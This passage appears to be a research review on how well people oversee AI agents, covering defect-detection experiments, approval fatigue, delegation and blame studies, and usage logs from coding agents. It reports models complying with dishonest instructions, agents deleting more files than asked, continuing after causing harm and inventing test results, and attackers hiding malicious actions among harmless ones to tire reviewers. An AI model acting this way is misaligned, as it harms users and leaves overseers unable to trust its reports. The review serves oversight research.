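Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. Confidence was almost as high for the defects they missed as for those they fixed, so asking participants how sure they were would not have identified the bad approvals.

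Nor did they miss the defects by doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made some check beyond the required tests. The trouble lay in what they checked:

- In 23 cases, the extra checks were generic, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 5 of those 35, they had the evidence in front of them and did not see what it meant.

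Most participants would therefore look diligent in a log of this work. To judge whether someone really examined the code, a manager would need to know what that person's tests could have revealed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Checking the work seems to depend on being able to do it, so any long-term loss of skill would also be a problem for oversight.

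Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said that a failure had made them suspect a trap. Overseers at work often never learn which of their approvals were wrong. Telling them might improve their checking, though this experiment cannot show how long the effect would last.

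There is some evidence that the effect of seeing a visible failure fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

They conclude that leaving final approval to a person is not enough to establish meaningful responsibility. The study supports this, but some participants were more responsible than others. All of them had the full requirements and a warning about the tests, and they could have tried a refund. An advanced programmer who relied on the supplied example had more control than she used. A beginner may have been unable to judge the code at all, in which case the person who made her its only reviewer bears more responsibility. The rates also depend heavily on the defects: participants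 fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. All the tasks were short and had no real consequences.

### A better display and false confidence

If people miss errors because an agent's trace is long and tedious, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explores this in three studies at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that can browse the web and run code.

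The first study looked at how people check the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so these rates are only loosely comparable. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a sensible-looking series of steps can make an overseer more trusting even when the result is wrong.

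The third study built the checklist into a new display, linked it to the trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each participant used both. The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual results:

*g* = correction × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation

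The correction factor is slightly less than 1 and keeps small samples from exaggerating the effect. The researchers follow the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For instance, when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. The difference is −41 seconds, negative because the new display was faster. Dividing it by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction.

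| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time over all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. With so few people, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% intervals for both times and for accuracy include zero, so the new display may have had no effect on them. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

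The rise in false confidence is nevertheless plausible, because the researchers followed the agent's own trace when they prepared the checklist by hand. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the overconfidence. This is an example of Shi and DiFranzo's worry about a system that explains and checks its own work. If the shop's agent records that a kettle came back, the clerk will find that claim more persuasive in a tidy summary of the trace.

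These participants reviewed work the agent had already finished, which is closer to the finance analyst's monthly sample of refunds than to a prompt for approval before payment. An error found after the work is done may be hard to undo.

### When more prompts mean less control

A cautious company might respond to all this by sending more actions to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could backfire. A guard, which is an automated filter, gives each action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest, meaning that it refers them to a human reviewer. The model then assumes that the reviewer tires:

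reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability falls to 80% by the 35th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too little, but escalating too many harmless actions uses up the reviewer's attention, so she approves dangerous ones later.

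Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.

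The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan did not measure fatigue in people and describes the simulation as a reason to measure it. Anthropic's figures support a decline but contradict the model's starting point, because the simulated reviewers begin perfect and Anthropic's testers began at about 17%.

A calculation with those percentages, purely as an illustration, shows how much that matters. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions among a much larger number of harmless ones. If all of them go to people, who catch 5% when prompts are many, they stop 50. Now suppose a filter refers only some actions to people and lets the rest run. With fewer prompts, people catch 17% of the dangerous actions they see. The filter helps only if

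0.17 × (share of dangerous actions passed on) > 0.05

so it must pass on more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the dangerous actions. If it passes on 60%, people stop 102. If it passes on 20%, they stop 34, which is worse than having no filter. Even a filter that passed on all 1,000 would lead to only 170 being stopped. Reducing the number of prompts can therefore help, but it can't make up for reviewers who miss most dangerous actions while they are fresh. A check that blocks actions by itself, as Anthropic's does, escapes this ceiling.

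The illustration also depends on the assumption that people would become more careful if they saw fewer prompts, which Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt. In a third group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among those who saw all 18 prompts. This suggests that a short list of prompts is not enough to make people strict, but it does not refute the idea of fatigue, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

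Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, using a language model to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Giving the reviewers different attitudes to risk made some disagreement inevitable, so the kappa does not measure how much human reviewers would differ.

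If human reviewers do differ, a company cannot fairly fault someone for approving a risky action until it has told her what counts as too risky. It also has to decide in advance how many approval prompts she will see and what they will show.

Companies should also be careful about treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A product that learned from past approvals to stop asking could therefore give an agent standing permission that the user never meant to grant.

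Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit. In the shop, a clerk's refusal of an $80 refund has little effect if the agent can then issue two $40 credits.

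## Experiments on delegating to machines and on assigning blame

An overseer is supposed to stop an agent from doing wrong, but a person who delegates work to an agent may gain from its misconduct. If the shop's manager earns a bonus for keeping refund costs down, she benefits when the agent turns away customers who are owed refunds, and she can say that she never told it to. How well accountability works then depends on whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them and whether others blame them for it.

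### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied delegators with a die-roll task used in hundreds of studies of cheating. A participant sees a die roll on a screen and reports the number. She earns one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

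Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple machine to report for them, in one of three ways:

- Explicit rules: they stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Examples: they chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six.
- A general goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

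In the first experiment, with 597 people, those assigned to a machine had to use it. In the second, with 801, they could choose whether to use it, and about half did. Honesty rates were nearly the same in both experiments.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a machine, with examples | About 50% |
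| Through a machine, with a general goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the drop by people's reluctance to appear dishonest to themselves or others, which leads many to give up some money. To profit through explicit rules, a participant has to write a plain lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". If she turns the dial towards profit instead, the machine picks rolls at random and changes them until the total is high enough. She collects the extra money without choosing a false number, and she can tell herself that she only asked for profit.

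The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial and when they compared the reported rolls directly, but neither check removes this problem. The drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules is harder to dismiss. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop, because those participants had to specify the lie explicitly.

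The shop's manager could write "reject valid claims over $50" or "keep refund costs down", and an agent might treat customers the same way under either instruction. Someone who read the second instruction would find nothing dishonest in it. To hold her to account, they would have to ask what she could have expected the agent to do with that goal, and whether she looked at the results.

People can also instruct current agents in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, they described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human assistants. In a second task, modelled on tax reporting, they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 82.9% of income on average, against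 85.0% for humans. The main risk on the delegator's side therefore seems to come from vague instructions rather than a special willingness to use machines for dishonest work.

Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports from a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### An employee who can say no

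The larger difference between humans and machines appeared when they received openly dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out instructions in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The difference in the die-roll task remained when humans received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for humans.

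The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which all date from 2023 or 2024. The agents that companies use in late 2026 may refuse to cheat much more often. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings about honesty, which is a reason not to assume that newer models do better. In the die-roll task, the other three usually kept cheating, even after a general reminder about fairness and integrity, unless the researchers ended the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls.

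A specific ban works only if somebody foresees that kind of cheating and builds the ban into the harness. A company could instead test a model on a wide range of wrongdoing before relying on it. For example, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests ten widely used models with illicit instructions based on court judgments from China and the United States.

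A company that replaces its clerks loses more than the refusals themselves. Suppose the manager tells five clerks to reject valid claims, and each has an independent 40% chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

so it is almost certain that at least one will refuse, and that clerk can tell someone else. Real clerks influence one another, and they risk their jobs rather than a few cents, so more of them would probably obey. Even so, the manager has to get her instruction past five people. When one agent handles all the refunds, she needs only one system to comply, and if it does, there may be no colleague who knows what she asked for.

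The record a machine leaves may make up for part of this. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But someone has to read the record, whereas a clerk can report a dishonest instruction without being asked.

### How a vague request changes the blame

Vagueness may also protect a delegator from other people's blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to judge a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

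| What the user did | Blame on user | Blame on AI | *d*<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Told the AI to "generate money quickly" | 50 | 74 | −0.48 |
| Only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign | 49 | 73 | −0.44 |

The last column gives the size of the difference. Like Hedges' *g*, it is measured in standard deviations, in this case the standard deviation of the differences between each participant's two ratings. A positive number means participants blamed the user more. The first difference is large and the other two are close to medium.

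The AI carried out the same theft each time, but readers blamed the user 37 points less when he left the method to the AI. The excuse that Köbis's participants could make to themselves therefore seems to persuade other people too, at least partly. Carro and Lagnado's story made the excuse easy to accept by stating that the user did not ask for a crime. Readers might have blamed him more if they suspected him of being vague on purpose.

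Participants also blamed humans more than machines for the same part in the theft. In another experiment, the AI gave the order to hack the bank and a human carried it out. Participants rated the human's blame at about 87 whether he gave the order or followed it, and the AI's at 57 for giving it and 47 for following it.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment with real money, points the same way. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own score or that of an agent, either a machine or another human, would count. According to the published version, the result changed another player's pay, and participants could later reward or punish one another. People whose machine failed were treated better than people who had failed themselves, but relying on another human gave no such protection. Only 41 people delegated to the machine, and not all of them had a bad outcome,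 so the comparison rests on a small group.

Few experiments vary how far the AI moves from advising towards acting. Liu and Li (2026) come close in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which uses versions of a story about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. They assigned 100 adults to each version and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were.

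| Division of work | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds documents and the human decides | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| AI recommends and the human can revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| AI does most of the analysis and the human confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points from the first version to the last, nearly two standard deviations. Participants apparently took into account how little a person contributes when she mainly checks for procedural errors. That is encouraging for a clerk who has to approve an agent's refunds all day. But the versions changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Liu and Li also cannot reconstruct why 18 of their 318 candidate records were left out. They did not test an agent that acts alone, since a human decided or confirmed in every version.

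### Whether the nearest human gets the most blame

Research on cars provides the best support for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; a version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both failed to act, the 786 participants in the first study rated the human about 17 points higher for blame and causal responsibility. The machine's rating also covered its manufacturer, so the company was blamed less than the human too.

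The machine seemed to receive less blame when it shared the car with a human. When it was the main driver and failed, its average rating was 68 if the second driver was also a machine but 57 if the second driver was a human, even though it had done the same thing in both cases.

This did not happen when only one driver made a mistake. If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, with no detectable difference between a human and a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total. The first two had a similar result, with blame going mainly to whoever had broken a rule or expectation, in settings that included driving, medicine and the military. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed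 automated vehicles more than human drivers in both easy and hard situations. The studies therefore conflict on whether people judge a machine more harshly than a human for a comparable mistake.

These experiments do not support the general claim that people blame the nearest human most. Carro and Lagnado's participants put more blame on the AI when the user had asked only for money, and Liu and Li's did so when the reviewer mostly confirmed the AI's work. The human seems most at risk of blame when she had a duty to intervene and did not. This may hold even when the duty is unrealistic, since *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that people blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. By naming a clerk as the approver of every refund, the shop may give her a duty that people will blame her for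 failing to meet, however little time she has.

Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, though he had done nothing different. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants also judged a company, and held it more responsible (70 on average) than the AI (49) or the patients involved (43). Whoever writes the report on an agent's mistake can therefore shift blame by choosing which people, companies and components to mention.

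### Blame that a machine cannot bear

An AI system cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a court, so any blame people assign to it must be reassigned to another party before it has legal effect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

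Three jurors began with the same division in one case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer takes on all of its system's fault, the new shares are 10%, 55% and 35%. Alternatively, everyone's share can grow in proportion:

new share = old share × 100 ÷ (100 − AI's share)

This gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. One of the three jurors chose the first result and another chose the second. The third assigned 25% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer ended up with less fault than before, although the facts of the case had not changed.

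By the first method, some of the AI's share of the blame passed to the user or the victim in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. That figure depends on the moral and legal position that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share. By the second method, the user or the victim still took on extra fault in 27% of those judgments. Some of these changes may simply be second thoughts, which Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out without a comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. But even the lower figure matters, because extra fault can reduce a victim's compensation.

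People may blame an AI more when it acts than when it advises. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37% of judgments about a system that deleted business files, but in fewer than 10% of judgments about one that produced a weight-loss plan, which a user passed to a friend. In the researchers' scenarios, however, the deployer helped cause the data loss but had no causal role in the weight-loss case, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of acting.

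Companies may encourage people to blame the machine by calling it an employee. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes a survey of 1,261 human-resources and finance managers by Wiles and her colleagues. In it, 31% said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on organisation or work charts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that workers are more likely to blame these AI "employees" for mistakes. Listing an agent on a chart makes it look as if it could answer for the work, but it cannot face consequences as a colleague would, and people who blame it may stop looking for the person who set its limits.

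It is less certain that a human-like appearance causes this. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises research in which people blamed an AI more when they thought it had a human-like mind. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, and the true correlations may be zero. However, their questions were about the AI systems jurors used in daily life, not the one on trial.

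Most of these experiments on blame make the judgment easier than it would be at work. Participants read a short account of what each party did, whereas an employer or a court may have to work this out from incomplete records. Participants also have nothing to lose and never meet the person harmed. A customer who has just lost money may blame the clerk they are speaking to because no one else is there, and a written story cannot test that. Carro and Lagnado, Liu and Li, and Nguyen and colleagues also did not ask about a manager who set the agent's limits months earlier, so their results cannot show whether people would think to blame that manager.

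## Usage records of how closely people check agents

Participants in an experiment have little at stake and usually know they are being studied. Logs of agents at work avoid both problems because they record what people approve, refuse and interrupt while doing their own jobs. But the company that keeps the logs often sells the agent. Many of the published figures on approval come from Anthropic and describe its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic gains when customers let the agent run for longer, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

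### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes as people gain experience. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent during a turn, which runs from when it starts working until it stops.

| Anthropic's figures | New users | Experienced users |
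|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving each step, they watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they move from approver towards observer. This would explain why the two rates rise together, since users who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more.

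The same figures are also consistent with a decline in oversight. A user who refuses a bad action at an approval prompt has no need to interrupt it. Suppose a new user stops the agent in 10% of turns, half the time by refusing a prompt and half the time by interrupting. If she later turns the prompts off and interrupts in 9% of turns, her interruptions have nearly doubled, but she stops the agent slightly less often.

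Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted them into these groups.

Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing how often people interrupt when auto-approval is on. Anthropic reports the interruption and auto-approval rates separately, each by user experience, so the people who interrupt most may not be those who auto-approve. The experienced users are also unusual. The data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more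 human input anyway.

In records from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude judged whether a person was involved and sometimes detected one where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. However, Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

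Independent data somewhat supports the more optimistic interpretation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of the supervision in these sessions. However, a language model identified the corrections, rejections and failure reports, and people who volunteer to publish their logs may be more careful than most.

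Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept. But an automated scanner found that this code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written entirely by people. The developers were clearly paying attention to some of the agent's work, but a person can object several times to a misplaced button without noticing that the page exposes customers' data.

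Users also cannot count on the agent to stop when it needs guidance. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone cannot show whether they do.

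Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. The first refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless actions she doesn't want. The second refuses one dangerous action and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97%, and no one can tell them apart from the log without working out which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers suggests the second user is more typical.

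When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. Several differences between plans and prompts could explain this:

- A plan describes the proposed work in terms of the user's goal, so she can compare it with what she wanted. A prompt shows a command whose effects she has to work out.
- Plans come up less often, so each one interrupts her less.
- She sees the plan before the work begins, when a change costs little. Refusing a command halfway through may stall the whole task.

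People also commonly reject plans as a way of asking for better ones. A developer might reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger. It does suggest that people will disagree with an agent when they have an opinion about its plan.

Someone who approves a plan can usually explain more than someone who approves a string of commands, because she has considered the purpose of the work. But a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. If the shop's agent proposed to check each claim against the returns policy and pay the valid ones, the manager would probably agree. She couldn't tell from the plan that the agent had no access to the record of returned parcels.

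The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts switched off. Some 62% of users have either turned prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can run almost any program. About half of command-line users have written standing rules that allow certain shell commands, and many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program allows practically anything.

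In many cases, staff decide what an agent can do only once, when they click "don't ask again", and the agent is still acting on that decision weeks later. A manager who sees only the approval log might conclude that they are deciding each time. Staff can still answer for the original choice, but only if the company keeps a record of it.

### Harm in the sessions that Anthropic flagged

Anthropic has also compared what went wrong under manual approval and under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

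Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap held at every level of severity. That fits the experiment with the testers, but these are percentages of flagged sessions, and the flagging could create such a gap by itself. The following invented numbers show how:

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
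|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Sessions flagged in total | 160 | 420 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The two methods are equally safe here, and the percentages differ only because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under the automated check. The real difference could be smaller or larger than Anthropic's figures suggest. Readers could tell only if Anthropic published how many sessions it flagged under each method and how many there were in total.

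Users also chose how to supervise the agent. If they kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, their sessions would contain more serious accidents however well they reviewed the prompts.

Using a model as the grader also risks making the automated check look safer than it was. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of its check had let through, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The grader had to make a similar judgement about what the user asked for, so it could have made the same mistake and recorded some unauthorised actions as requested. People could test for this by reading a sample of the sessions without knowing how each had been supervised.

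### When users report damaged files

Public complaints come from people who noticed damage or a weakness, rather than from a company's own flags. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws its 290 reports from bug trackers, forums, social media, blogs and a government database of security flaws, covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not been shown to hurt anyone.

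The researchers wrote the categories by hand, had an AI agent apply them to every report, and then reviewed its labels. One report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Harness, such as a filter the agent could get round | 218 |
| Model, such as deleting more than the user asked | 168 |
| User review | 105 |

In 80 of the user-review cases, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. These counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

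The counts cannot show how risky auto-approval is, because people who post publicly are more likely to have lost something important and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. If most sessions in these products ran without approval prompts, auto-approval could account for 80 reports without being more dangerous than manual review.

They are more useful for working out who had a part in each failure. One person using the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user chose to remove the protection, but Cursor's designers could have offered a way to let the agent delete only the duplicates. The study argues that rigid settings like this lead people to disable protection altogether.

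Auto-approval also makes it more important that someone can detect and repair mistakes afterwards. In 68% of the reports that describe how the agent behaved after causing harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully reversed. A person who planned to check the work at the end might have found the damage too late to undo all of it, and could not have relied on the agent to report it.

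### When a company doubles its output

Software teams normally have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes, because a colleague reviews a developer's proposed code changes, known as a pull request, before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

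By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level in early 2025. By then, the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
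|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew, to roughly 310 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99 (0.32 × 310). The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but much more slowly than the total.

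There is little sign that reviewers took AI-written code less seriously. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The bigger problem was the volume of changes, and late in the study the company began sending some of them through AI review and automatic approval. An engineering manager can be asked to justify that policy even though she never saw the changes approved under it.

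Some of the usual warning signs of falling quality did not appear. The share of pull requests the company accepted (merged) fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge and reversal rates are much weaker evidence that anyone understood the code. A merge shows that a change got through review, and the merge rate can stay high because review has become easier to pass. A reversal requires somebody to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most defects that the tests did not reveal, and such defects could remain in a product for months without affecting either rate. The share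 of changes that are reversed can also fall when a company adds many new changes, even if the number of reversals is growing. At this company, AI use was associated with about 1.4 times as many reversals per developer.

Approving code without reading it is a problem for accountability even if the code is perfect. If the code later fails because a customer uses it in an unexpected way, someone has to explain how it works and why the company built it that way, and a developer who never read it can't do that.

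Approval without a comment does not prove that the reviewer failed to read the change, since she may have studied it carefully and found nothing to say. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on it, so other companies may see less pressure on review.

### Records of review and evidence of understanding

AI-generated code also seems to get little review in public software projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest, and people often took part by steering an agent rather than judging the code separately. Counting every logged review as human oversight would therefore badly overstate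 how much oversight there was.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with findings that people check agents less, because the study includes only cases where a review took place. People may put more work into the AI-written changes they review while leaving many others unreviewed.

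Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong for accountability, since a person who approves work she doesn't understand can still be asked why she approved it. But a forum can't tell from her approval whether she can explain the work. Bodkin et al. also point out that a count of interventions has the same weakness, because a developer can keep sending back code that fails without ever learning how it works.

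They propose testing understanding directly at companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. No one person would need to know everything, but somebody on the team would have to understand each important part. Until the team could explain the work well enough, it would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it.

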